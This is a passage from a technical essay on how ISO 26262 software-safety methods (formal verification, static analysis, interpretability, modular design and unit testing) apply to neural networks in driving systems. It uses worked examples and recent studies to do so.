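| What the team must show | What a proof about the network contributes |
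|---|---|
| The unit meets its safety requirements | Strong evidence for the requirements that the property expresses, within the region |
| The code matches its design | Nothing about the inference code, which needs its own reviews and static analysis |
| The unit has no unintended functions | Excludes the behaviour that the property forbids, within the region |
| The unit works with its hardware | Little, unless the team verifies the number format and operations used in the car |
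| The hardware has enough resources | Nothing |

Where the first row of this table applies, formal verification provides coverage that no test campaign can. With ten possible strengths each, Ghalan and colleagues' 133 positions would give 10¹³³ combinations to test. The verifier covered all of them, and every strength in between, in a few minutes.

How much of the requirement a proof covers depends mainly on the network's inputs. For the braking network, the proven region can include every speed at which the car drives, and the team can trace the property to a requirement for firm braking, so the proof is good evidence at ASIL C or D. For a camera network, a team might prove that small pixel changes do not affect the result for 1,000 photographs of stop signs, but the next image from the car's camera will almost certainly fall outside all 1,000 regions. These proofs are better evidence than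 1,000 ordinary tests, but closer to tests than to a proof that the car recognises stop signs.

A proof also applies to only one set of parameters, so the team has to rerun the verifier after retraining. The team can keep the property and the review that justified it.

### A correct proof of an inadequate property

Suppose that in the braking example one unit of speed is 20 m/s and one unit of acceleration is 8 m/s². The proved property then requires braking of at least 4 m/s² at closing speeds between 12 and 20 m/s, and no braking below 12 m/s. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop, so it can satisfy the property and still hit a stationary obstacle 40 metres away.

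A stricter limit would help, but the network has a more basic flaw. It has no input for the distance to the obstacle, so it brakes equally hard at 10 metres and at 100. The verifier cannot detect this because the property does not include distance. An engineer could notice it immediately by comparing the property with the safety goal.

The steering study by Ghalan and colleagues includes a clear-weather certificate that the team acknowledges is true but uninformative. They measured how far fog, darkness or low sun made the network's steering differ from its steering in clear weather. In clear weather this difference is zero by definition, so the network passes however badly it steers. The team relied on simulated drives to check clear-weather steering.

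The same choice also affects the result for the network trained in all four conditions, which passed formal verification for low sun on the city road. In the simulated drives, however, it strayed up to 2.19 feet (0.67 metres) from the lane centre, which equals the whole available margin at the published precision. It strayed up to 1.30 feet even in clear weather, and the verified property did not include that error.

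The region can also be inadequate. If the team had checked only full-strength fog and low sun, the network trained in clear weather would have passed both checks on the city road, even though the car left its lane on every simulator lap in both conditions.

The team also had to change the property during the study. It first limited the largest steering deviation in any single image, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly, and no choice of limit fixed that. After comparing the results with simulated drives, the team switched to limiting the average deviation along the road. The verifier could have checked either version equally well, so the justification for the property has to come from the hazard analysis, vehicle dynamics and driving tests.

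## What can reviews, coding rules and static analysis check?

A proof about a network holds in the car only if the car's inference code computes the function that the verifier analysed. Part 6 has many methods for checking ordinary code, including reviews, coding rules and static analysis, which examines a program without running it. These methods suit the inference code well, but they can check much less about the network's parameters.

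### One layer with four mistakes

This C function should compute one layer with N_IN inputs and N_OUT outputs. The parameter file stores the weights W row by row, with one row per output.

```c
void layer(const float *W, const float *b,
           const float *x, float *h)
{
    for (int i = 0; i <= N_OUT; i++) {
        float sum;
        for (int j = 0; j < N_IN; j++) {
            sum += W[j * N_OUT + i] * x[j];
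        }
        h[i] = (sum > 0.0f) ? sum : 0.0f;
    }
}
```

The outer loop runs once too often. In C, the indices of h run from 0 to N_OUT − 1, so the last pass writes beyond the end of the array, possibly over another variable. The variable "sum" has no initial value, so the addition starts with whatever was in memory. The code never uses the biases b. The index j * N_OUT + i reads W by column, but the file stores it by row.

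A careful reviewer could find all of these mistakes. In a walk-through, the author typically leads colleagues through the code. In an inspection, reviewers follow a formal procedure, often with a checklist that includes array limits and starting values. The wrong weight order is the hardest to spot, because a reviewer also needs the description of the parameter file.

To detect unreachable code and endless loops, control flow analysis traces the order in which statements can run. It finds neither in the function. Data flow analysis traces where a program writes and reads each value. It shows that the function reads "sum" before setting it and never reads "b".

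Static code analysis usually compares code with a list of rules. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes 57 coding rules for C and 107 for C++, based on the priorities of engineers at AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. The rules cover matters such as checking pointers before use, staying within buffers and handling error returns. A rule about buffers would catch the faulty loop.

Abstract interpretation, which has its own row in the 2018 edition's Table 7, calculates a range that contains every value a variable could take. Here it finds that i can reach N_OUT and warns about h[i]. Because the ranges may be too wide, some warnings are false alarms. But if a sound analyser gives no warning about array limits, no input can cause an out-of-bounds access. Engineers have used this method to prove that airliners' flight-control software has no run-time errors.

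Static analysis can also rule out overflow. Suppose the car uses 8-bit integers from −128 to 127 for weights and inputs. The largest product is 16,384, and the sum of two such products exceeds the 16-bit limit of 32,767. A 32-bit sum is safe for 1,000 inputs, because it cannot exceed about 16.4 million.

These automatic analyses may all miss the wrong weight order, because every index lies inside the array once the team has corrected the loop. The neuron from the first example has inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.8 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.1, and should output 0. If the layer also has a second neuron with weights 0.3 and 0.6, reading by column gives the first neuron the weights 0.8 and 0.3, and it outputs 1.5. Comparing the layer's outputs with those of a trusted implementation would expose the error immediately.

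### Coding rules for the inference code

Most of the coding guidelines (Table 1 in both editions) and unit design principles (2011, Table 8; 2018, Table 6) are easy to apply to such a function. A language subset such as MISRA C, which restricts C to its safer features, forbids reading a variable before setting it. Strong typing can prevent code from reading weights in the wrong order if the programmer defines separate types for matrices stored by row and by column. A naming convention helps less, but a reviewer would probably question code that indexes an array called "weights_by_row" by column.

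A trained network can follow the rule against dynamic variables because its layer sizes never change, so the program can reserve all its memory before the car moves. The rule against recursion applies to functions that call themselves, not to recurrent networks, because a program can feed a network's earlier output back into it with an ordinary loop.

Pointers are harder to avoid, especially in libraries for graphics processors. A team can confine them to a few small functions and check the array sizes there. ISO/IEC also says that some traditional rules, including those on dynamic objects and variables, do not always suit modern object-oriented programming.

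Code that follows the coding rules can still mishandle a bad value. If a damaged weight becomes NaN ("not a number"), the sum becomes NaN too. The comparison sum > 0 is then false, so the function outputs 0, which hides the damage. An inspector who knows how computers handle NaN might ask for the program to check the weights when it loads the file.

### The same methods applied to the parameters

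Suppose the team corrects the function and trains the network twice, first with wheelchair users in the data and then without. The same code processes both parameter files, which have the same size and format, so the code checks described above give identical results. However, the second network may fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

| Method | Inference code | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
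| Walk-through, inspection | Work as usual | Reviewers can check the file's version and array sizes, but not what the values do |
| Control flow analysis | Works, with few branches to examine | The layers run in the same order whatever the values |
| Data flow analysis | Finds unset and unused variables | Shows which neurons feed which, but not what they recognise |
| Static code analysis | Works | No coding standard for weights, though tools can check stated properties |
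| Abstract interpretation | Can prove the absence of run-time errors | Can use the values to limit each neuron's range |
| Language subsets | Work | Nothing to restrict |
| Naming rules | Work | Can cover each layer's array, but not individual weights |
| Limits on pointers and recursion | Work, with exceptions for some libraries | Nothing to limit |

Of these methods, abstract interpretation can check the most about a network's parameters. Using the same interval bounds as network verifiers, an analyser can show that no value in the network overflows. That property applies to any program, but the team has to specify a useful limit on braking.

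Salay and Czarnecki suggest another way to apply the same row, which the 2011 edition calls semantic code analysis (Table 9). They interpret it as translating a model into an equivalent form that existing tools can analyse. For example, a team could extract an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, from a recurrent network. The team doesn't need to understand the original weights, but it does need evidence that the automaton behaves like the network.

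Whether static code analysis works for a neural network depends partly on its purpose. *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025), a presentation from the safety assessor exida, lists it among the techniques "not directly applicable" to typical AI models. The presentation gives the objective of the analysis as confirming that developers followed a coding standard, and no such standard exists for weights. Salay and Czarnecki consider the method usable because they count property checking as part of it. A team that claims to have used static code analysis on a network should specify whether it checked compliance with a coding standard or properties of the network.

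### Between the library and the parameters

ISO/IEC distinguishes general libraries from use-specific models, but a project also has code that falls between the two and describes the model by listing its layers, their sizes and their connections. ISO/IEC considers inspections, walk-throughs, and control and data flow analysis applicable to this code as well as to the libraries, although the results are less expressive than for traditional code.

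Such a description shows a reviewer, for example, whether the network takes colour images and how many classes it can output. If there is a class for cyclists but none for wheelchair users, the reviewer can ask which class should include wheelchair users, but the description cannot show whether the network learned to classify them that way.

ISO/IEC compares a model without its parameters to a compiler or basic software library, because such a model contains little knowledge about the application. Existing safety methods can often cover its implementation. Most of the knowledge is in the parameters. For a simple linear model, an engineer may have chosen the parameters by hand and can then justify each one, but this is rarely possible for a neural network.

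A review of the original layer code may not cover what the car runs. Developers may train a network in TensorFlow and then convert it with TensorRT into a program for the car, and such converters can merge layers or change the number format. The team therefore needs evidence for the conversion as well. ISO/IEC describes TensorRT as certified, but considers certification difficult for the commercial tools that developers typically use.

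### A clear requirement and an unreadable implementation

The second main obstacle Salay and Czarnecki identify, after the missing specification, is non-interpretability, meaning that nobody can read the model's parameters. Every trained model encodes knowledge, but some encodings are easier to understand. A Bayesian network represents how variables influence one another, so in one built for weather forecasting, a node might stand for temperature or type of precipitation. A neuron in a neural network usually has no such meaning.

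Reviewers can't manually check a neural network's logic, even when its specification is complete. In code for a radar tracker's matching rule, a reviewer can find the comparison and check the distance limit. If a team trained a network to do the same job, testers could still use the rule to judge any output, but a reviewer might face several hundred weights, none of them equal to the limit.

Size matters here. An engineer can read the two-neuron braking network by eye, but not a camera network with millions of parameters.

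Salay and Czarnecki add that engineers need some understanding of an implementation to interpret the results of formal verification and static analysis. A warning about the faulty loop identifies a line to correct, but a counterexample for a network identifies only an input that fails. It doesn't show which weights to change, so the team will probably retrain the network, which changes many weights at once.

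They propose requiring the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and making the team justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. This could help with a cruise control function with a few inputs. It may change little for camera images because, according to ISO/IEC, even decision trees, which people generally consider interpretable, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

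### Explanations that count as evidence

Another option is to keep the network and explain its decisions afterwards. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe how the model actually reached its decision, from justifications, which a model learns by imitating how people might explain a decision. They accept only introspective explanations as a basis for assurance.

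For example, a driving system might stop at a junction and produce the sentence "the light is red". The light may be red even though the network responded to the brake lights of the car ahead. The sentence would satisfy a passenger but mislead an engineer who wanted to know what the car does when there is no car ahead.

A model can pass a test for the wrong reason. Salay and Czarnecki regard this as a form of unintended functionality, and propose that teams analyse why each test passed or failed. They also want evidence that the features a model uses are causally related to its output. For example, average image brightness would be an unacceptable feature for a pedestrian detector to use, even if it correlated strongly with pedestrians in the data.

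Partial explanations, such as heat maps that mark the parts of an image or network that contributed to a decision, can help engineers find causes. But ISO/IEC argues that understanding a network's middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, since unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate the explanation. Current research does not meet this demanding criterion.

### Inspecting networks with the methods of 2026

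Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network through its internal computations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, developers still build increasingly powerful systems without fully understanding how they work. But two studies from the same year show what a reviewer of a vision or driving network could now examine.

Both start from the observation that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore rewrite a list of internal values z as a sum of directions d:

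z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

For any one input, most of the numbers x are zero. The researchers hope each direction, or feature, then represents one thing a person can recognise.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a network that plans a car's path from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and an instruction to turn or go straight. It found four groups of features that tend to be active together. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the instruction with 98.3% accuracy overall, but 86.4% for right turns.

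Because the instruction is one of the network's inputs, that result shows that the features preserve the instruction but gives little evidence about how well they represent the road. In a separate test that recombined the inputs, the image and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for about 33% of the variation in the features. The instruction and recent motion alone accounted for the remaining 67%.

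The experiments with edited images are more useful for a reviewer. Gagvani and colleagues changed only the colour of a traffic light, from green to red. A small set of features shifted strongly, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. The researchers then increased individual features by hand to see whether the planned braking changed as expected. This intervention tests whether a feature affects the decision, which an introspective explanation has to establish.

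Across red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the direction of the braking change matched expectations in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. A reviewer who saw a feature respond to pedestrians could therefore conclude very little about whether that feature makes the car brake. The team also tested only planned paths on recorded data, where the car's actions do not affect what it sees next.

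In the other study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) examined an aircraft network that locates the corners of a runway in camera images. They consider a full account of such a network out of reach, so they aimed to check only whether its output relies mainly on the runway or on the style of the picture.

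Their images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite pictures. A feature that was active about equally often in all four counted as "contentful", and one concentrated in some sources counted as "stylistic". The team set the boundary at the median, so half of the 512 features were contentful by definition. It then scored the network's reliance on each feature:

score = ‖W d‖ × average |x|

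W contains the weights of the output layer, so ‖W d‖ measures how strongly that layer responds to the feature. Contentful features received 82% of the total score. The team also displayed the image patches that most strongly activated selected features. The patches for contentful features showed runway markings, tarmac edges and horizons. A certification reviewer can look at these patches, and this is probably the closest anyone has come to inspecting such a network.

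But the score did not separate a good network from a poor one. A second network, trained without a pretrained starting point, scored 80%. The difference between the two scores was within the variation between training runs, but the second network's median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues note that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated position of the aircraft by hundreds of metres. A network could pass this inspection and still be too inaccurate to use.

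The features reproduce only a little over 90% of the variation in the network's internal values, and the rest could affect a decision. If all four image sources show clear skies, a feature that depends on clear skies will count as contentful.

A carmaker could use the same approach to look for a feature that responds to wheelchairs. However, the detector might not use a feature that the carmaker finds, and if the carmaker finds none, the detector might still recognise wheelchair users through a combination of other features. Testing the detector on images of wheelchair users would show more directly whether it detects them. If it failed, the features might help explain why, so for now these methods are more useful for diagnosing test results than for replacing an inspection.

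For certification, Valentin and colleagues want to know how completely the features cover the network's internal values and whether the features stay stable after retraining. They also call for a formal specification of which features should be contentful for a given task. For a pedestrian detector, this would require deciding which internal features a correct network needs, even though nobody can yet define which images show a pedestrian.

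## Can a network be modular and of limited complexity?

Engineers could check a network more easily if they could divide it into small parts and check these one at a time. Part 6 keeps ordinary software manageable in this way. Its principles for the software architecture are in Table 3 of both editions, and five of them concern how developers divide a program:

- A hierarchical structure builds larger components from smaller ones, so a reviewer can work through one level at a time.
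- Restricted size and complexity keep each component small enough to review and test thoroughly. The 2011 edition mentions only size.
- Restricted interfaces leave fewer values to specify and check where components connect.
- Strong cohesion means that everything in a component serves one purpose, so a changed requirement affects few components.
- Loose coupling means that a change or fault in one component has little effect on the others.

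The remaining principles in the 2018 table cover scheduling, interrupts, memory separation and shared resources. They apply to the inference code and the processor that runs it.

### Layers, branches and whole networks

Consider a multi-task network that finds pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights in a camera image. A large shared part processes the image first, and three smaller branches then compute one kind of output each. An engineer could try to treat a layer, a branch or the whole network as a component:

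| Principle | One layer | One branch | The whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical structure | Has a fixed place in the sequence, but no defined subtask | Sits below the shared part | Fits into the car's software like any other component |
| Restricted size and complexity | Easy to limit, though one layer can hold a million parameters | Often small, but useless without the shared part | Hard to limit for camera images |
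| Restricted interfaces | Often thousands of numbers without individual meanings | Simple output, but the same kind of input as a layer | An image goes in, and boxes and labels come out |
| Strong cohesion | Weak in the shared part, which serves all three tasks | Strong, with one task | Weaker with every task that developers add |
| Loose coupling | Later layers depend on its exact parameters | Depends on the shared part, but not on the other branches | Replaceable if the output format and typical errors stay similar |

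A layer fits the principles worst, even though it looks like a natural component in a diagram of the network. A tester can check its arithmetic in isolation, but nobody can specify which numbers it should output for an image of a pedestrian, so nobody can test whether it contributes correctly to detecting one.

People can judge the output of each branch. If developers freeze the shared part and retrain only the pedestrian branch, the lane and traffic-light outputs do not change. But if the shared part discards the details that distinguish a wheelchair from a bicycle, the pedestrian branch cannot recover them. The developers then have to retrain the shared part, which can change all three outputs.

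### Measuring complexity

Part 6 also lists low complexity as a topic for coding guidelines (Table 1 in both editions). A common measure is cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decisions in a routine plus one. Teams often limit it to about 10.

A routine that computes an entire network needs three nested loops, over the layers, the neurons in each layer and the inputs of each neuron. It also needs one condition for the ReLU. Its cyclomatic complexity is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, regardless of how many parameters the network has.

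The cyclomatic complexity depends on how the programmer writes the code. Without loops, a network with 20 ReLUs needs 20 separate conditions, which gives a complexity of 21. This code would exceed the limit, although it computes the same function as the version with loops.

Counting the ReLUs' on-off patterns measures the function's complexity more directly. Twenty ReLUs allow at most 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, each with its own linear formula. If all 20 ReLUs are in one layer and the network has two inputs, each ReLU switches along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Twenty lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, so at most 211 patterns can occur. With 20 inputs, all 1,048,576 patterns can occur.

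The number of parameters is no better as a guide, as the verification contest showed. For formal verification, the number of ReLUs that can switch within the region of interest is more useful. In the two-neuron braking network, neither ReLU switches while the car drives forward, but both can once the region includes reversing. This count depends on the region as well as the network, so a team cannot set a limit for the network alone. It also does not measure whether a person could understand the network. Salay and colleagues made a similar point about Part 6, that it is hard to judge whether a learned component is too complex if nobody can see how it works.

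### The argument against end-to-end networks

An end-to-end network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands or a path for the car. Salay and colleagues give the example of a 2016 network that computed steering from camera images, without separate components for detecting lanes or planning a path. They argue that such a network has no software units in the usual sense of parts that developers can build independently of the architecture.

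Salay and colleagues argue that any parts with distinct functions an engineer might find in a trained network, such as a group of neurons that responds to lane markings, emerge during training and are unstable. Retraining on slightly different data can change them arbitrarily, so a reviewer who approved the lane-marking neurons in one version might not find them in the next.

This is a good argument against carrying approval over from one version to the next, but a weaker one against assessing a single version. Once training ends, the parameters are fixed, and so is any structure they contain. The reviewer could in principle repeat the work for the June version, much as a team reruns a verifier after retraining.

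"Arbitrarily" may also be too strong. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks to compute five arithmetic rules at once. They added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and measured how strongly the weights in each layer specialised in individual rules. A strong penalty raised the median score for the deepest of three hidden layers from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883, while the first layer stayed much less specialised. Independently trained networks showed the same general pattern, but different weights can take on each rule, so a reviewer would still have to find the parts again in each network.

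Salay and colleagues also objected that an end-to-end network can in some cases need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture. This may worry large manufacturers less today. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati, a trade news site. But even a fleet that size records few examples of the rarest dangerous situations.

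In their conclusion, Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level. They acknowledge that this rule would not be enough on its own, since a team could comply by declaring the entire architecture one component. The limits on size and cohesion are supposed to prevent this, but they depend on the complexity measures that work poorly for networks.

### What manufacturers build now

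Carmakers have moved towards end-to-end networks anyway. Gagvani and colleagues describe a shift over the past decade from hand-built modules for perception, planning and control to models that learn driving decisions directly from sensor data. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its old code for an end-to-end design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi as other companies using this approach.

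Tesla's reasons bear on the principle of restricted interfaces. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argues that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined, in remarks quoted in the blog post *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. He has also discussed animals on the road, which may intend to cross or stay put. A perception module might report "animal, 12 metres, stationary" and omit the posture that suggests what the animal will do next. A small interface is easy to check, but it leaves out any information its designers did not think to include. In a single network, training can preserve such details if they improve the driving. Elluswamy concedes that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first.

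Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has chosen a design between separate modules and a pure end-to-end network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's early collection of separate modules for pedestrians, cars and green lights as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models. But it rejects pure end-to-end networks because people can't easily understand how they reach decisions, and it told Axios that such systems did not meet its safety bar. The post gives no figures comparing the designs, and Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer.

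Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's own design. One component combines camera, laser and radar data. Another uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third predicts how other road users will behave and generates paths for the car. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers without individual meanings, but the model also produces structured data such as objects, their attributes and the road layout. *ML at Waymo*, a presentation by Tsui (2026), shows both objects and embeddings passing between the components.

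The structured data give testers something to check, though only part of what influences the driving. Suppose the object list has room for 50 objects with eight values each, or 400 numbers in total. A tester can write such a list by hand, with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, and see whether the planned path brakes. Now suppose there is also an embedding with 256 values for each cell of a 200 by 200 grid. It contains 10,240,000 numbers, and no tester could write a meaningful one by hand. If the planning component uses both, it can receive a correct object list and still plan a dangerous path because of the embedding. (These sizes are invented for illustration.)

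Waymo's components are also closely coupled during training, because error signals pass back through the whole model. This lets the perception part adapt to what the planning part needs, but it can also make each part depend on the specific behavior of the other. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports this effect in networks built from separate modules. Dense training produced specialized modules that depended on each other, while sparse training, which limits how many modules handle an input, made each module work on its own. The study concerned image recognition, so it only suggests a similar risk for driving systems.

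Other designs produce intermediate outputs as a by-product. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives a typical loss function for training them:

L = L_perception + β · L_planning

The first term penalises mistakes about the scene, the second penalises bad paths, and β sets the balance between them. The network learns to report objects as well as plan a path, which helps engineers diagnose failures. EMMA, a research model from Waymo, also outputs paths, objects and elements of the road layout from camera images.

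But the network may not use the outputs it produces alongside the path to compute the path. It might report a pedestrian correctly but compute the path from other internal values, so that deleting the pedestrian from the reported list would not change the path. Gagvani and colleagues accordingly say that intermediate outputs offer clues about a model's understanding of a scene, but little insight into how the network works inside.

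Some recent systems leave even less to inspect. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses perception modules only as teachers during training. One module helps the driving network discard irrelevant background, and another helps it represent similar traffic situations in similar ways. This improved all six driving models tested on the NAVSIM benchmarks, by 1.4 points for one model and 1.0 for another. The car does not need to run the teachers, so it gives a tester no perception output to examine. *Latent-WAM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the carmaker Changan and several Chinese institutes, also uses unlabelled internal representations for end-to-end driving.

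NVIDIA and the robotaxi company Motional have instead added explanations. NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a written reasoning trace, and the team tested the model on vehicles. Motional and researchers at MIT developed CW-Net, which relates a planning network's decisions to concepts people understand. They ran it on a real self-driving car, where the explanations improved the driver's understanding of the planner. Explanations can help a reviewer, but they don't divide the network into components a team could test or replace separately.

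### Cutting a trained network into modules

If training does not produce separate components, developers could try to extract them afterwards. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), a paper from the supplier Continental, proposes this. Engineers would first find places in the network that represent concepts people understand. They would then remove weak connections, split the network at those places and retrain the pieces if necessary. They could then assess each piece separately.

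Schwalbe and Schels tested only whether they could find the concepts. They used a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy and looked for the digits on speed-limit signs. For each digit, they trained a small linear detector on the values in one inner layer, and then compared the area where it reported the digit with the digit's true position:

score = overlapping area / combined area

For the digit 3, the best training method averaged a score of 0.473, where 1 is a perfect match. The same method scored 0.094 when the detector was not first trained on a balanced set of examples. The layer evidently contains information about the digit, but a detector that scores 0.473 is a poor basis for an interface. An interface made only of digits would also lose other information in the layer that the next part of the network needs, such as the sign's shape and colour.

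In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) took 16 small networks that sorted simple images, such as handwritten digits, into ten classes, and split each network into ten modules, one per class. The module for the digit 0, for example, only has to answer "0" or "not 0".

To make this module, they fed images of zeros into the network and removed the connections it did not use for them. The resulting module classified every image as "0" because it could no longer recognise anything else. They therefore restored some connections that the network used for other digits, and merged the nine other outputs into a single "not 0" output. All ten modules vote on each image. If several modules or none identify the image as their digit, the most confident module determines the result.

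The recombined modules were at least as accurate as the original network in nine of the 16 cases, and the average loss in accuracy was 0.01 percentage points. One network gained 3.45 points, and without it the average loss would be about 0.24 points. The largest loss was 2.14 points.

The modules were far from separate, however. Pan and Rajan measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which is 0 for two modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. For their final method it ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. Another version of the method produced much less overlap, at a high price. These are the results for the digit network with one hidden layer:

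| Version | Accuracy | Overlap between modules |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.91% | – |
| Final method | 94.90% | 0.43 |
| Method with least overlap | 23.09% | 0.04 |

The modules aren't much simpler than the original network either. Where accuracy held up, about 34% of a module's connections were inactive on average. Ten modules, each with 66% of its connections active, have about 6.6 times as many active connections in total as the original network, so a reviewer would have more to check.

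Voting also couples the modules. Suppose a pedestrian module outputs 80% confidence for an image and a cyclist module outputs 70%, so the system reports a pedestrian. If the team replaces the cyclist module with one that outputs 90% for the same image, the system reports a cyclist, even though the pedestrian module is unchanged. Testing the pedestrian module alone would not reveal the new result.

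Later studies applied the approach to other kinds of network. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) found some loss of performance in all nine combinations of network and data set. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) found only a very small loss. In *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), the laboratory behind this work argues that developers can trace a faulty behaviour to a module and replace that module. That would be valuable for safety, but the voting example suggests that they would have to retest the whole system after each replacement.

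### Training for modularity

Developers can reduce the overlap by training the network to be modular from the start. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan et al., 2024) adds three terms to the loss function. They favor activating the same neurons for images of the same class, different neurons for images of different classes, and few neurons for each image.

They compare activations with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 if no neuron is active in both. Suppose three neurons output 3, 4 and 0 for a pedestrian and 4, 3 and 0 for a cyclist. The similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, so training pushes the two sets of activations apart. If the neurons instead output 0, 0 and 5 for the cyclist, the similarity is 0 and the two classes use separate neurons.

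In the best cases, a module had on average only 2.1% of the original network's weights, and modules shared 1.4%. The recombined modules kept the original accuracy. This is a large improvement on Pan and Rajan's modules, and makes inspecting or verifying modules separately look more realistic. But when Ngo and colleagues replaced weak modules with better ones, accuracy rose by 12.04% on average for the replaced class, and by 3.52% for the other classes, so replacing one module still affected classes that the team had not intended to change.

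Accuracy may also be the wrong test of whether a split preserves a network's behaviour. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, concentrate on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input changes the predicted class. For a network with boundary B, they consider all inputs within a distance τ:

N = {x : dist(x, B) ≤ τ}

A valid decomposition must produce the same outputs as the original network on all but a small permitted share ε of N. Its components must also overlap little and be substantially smaller than the original, because otherwise ten identical copies of the original would count as a valid decomposition.

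Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 200 lie near a boundary, and the split changes the answer for 50 of those 200. Overall agreement is still 99.5%, but a quarter of the borderline answers have changed. If some changes correct old mistakes and others introduce new ones, accuracy might stay the same. For a car, a changed answer could matter most on borderline images, which could include a person in dark clothing beside a lamp post.

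Lee and colleagues found that language networks largely passed this test, while vision networks frequently failed it. They suggest that many visual tasks may have intrinsic barriers to decomposition. This is a problem for applying Part 6, since camera perception is the main automotive use of large networks. Where a split passed, the smaller components were easier to verify formally, so a team with a suitable network has a practical reason to try splitting it.

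### Choosing the software unit

The choice of software unit affects which method tables apply. Henriksson, Borg and Englund proposed treating a learned component as a single software unit. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, reject this starting point. They want development of the learned component to begin with the definition of the vehicle function in Part 3 and continue through system design before it reaches the software. They also exclude end-to-end networks from their proposal.

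The disagreement is partly about when the work starts, and a team could follow both proposals. It could derive data requirements and acceptable errors at the vehicle level, as Radlak and colleagues propose, and still test the finished network as one unit.

ISO has since included a three-page annex on the question, Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements, so a team must still justify where it draws the unit boundaries.

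A boundary is sensible if a tester can specify what data should cross it. For a pedestrian detector, the sensible unit is usually the whole network, since people can label its images and judge its bounding boxes. In the multi-task network, the team can test each branch's output separately, but should treat the shared part and all three branches as one unit whenever it retrains the shared part. In a system like Waymo's, the object list can serve as a boundary for testing perception, but testing the planner also requires realistic embeddings, which the team must generate by running the perception component.

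An end-to-end network has no such boundary between the camera and the steering. If a team declares it a single unit, the Part 6 tables on integration (2018, Tables 10 to 12) can cover only its connections to the rest of the software. Any mistake in perception that does not affect the steering during the tests will then go unnoticed, even if it would affect the steering on another road.

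## Do the test methods and code coverage metrics carry over?

Part 6 lists five kinds of unit test and four ways to derive test cases, and it calls for measuring how much of the code the tests run. Most of the test methods, with some changes, work on a trained network. The coverage metrics work on the inference code but give almost no information about the parameters. Researchers have proposed replacement metrics since 2017, but none reliably indicates how well a set of tests finds faults.

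### Five kinds of unit test

The 2018 edition grades the tests as follows (Table 7):

| Method | A | B | C | D | What a tester can compare a network with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | Stated properties and labelled examples |
| Interface test | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | The agreed form of its inputs and outputs |
| Fault injection test | + | + | + | ++ | The undamaged network |
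| Resource usage evaluation | + | + | + | ++ | Limits on time and memory |
| Back-to-back comparison | + | + | ++ | ++ | The same network before conversion |

Requirements-based tests can check a network against its partial specification, but beyond that a tester needs images that somebody has labelled. Testers can save some labelling with metamorphic testing, which checks invariance on altered images. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a rule of this kind from *DeepTest* (2017), a tool for testing steering networks:

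(error on the altered image)² ≤ λ × (mean squared error on the original images)

The tester chooses λ. If the mean squared error is 4 square degrees and λ is 4, the rule allows the steering angle for an altered image to be wrong by up to 4 degrees. With the same λ, a network with a mean squared error of 25 may be wrong by up to 10 degrees, so the rule allows less accurate networks larger errors. A fixed limit, like the one Ghalan and colleagues derived from the lane width, avoids this problem.

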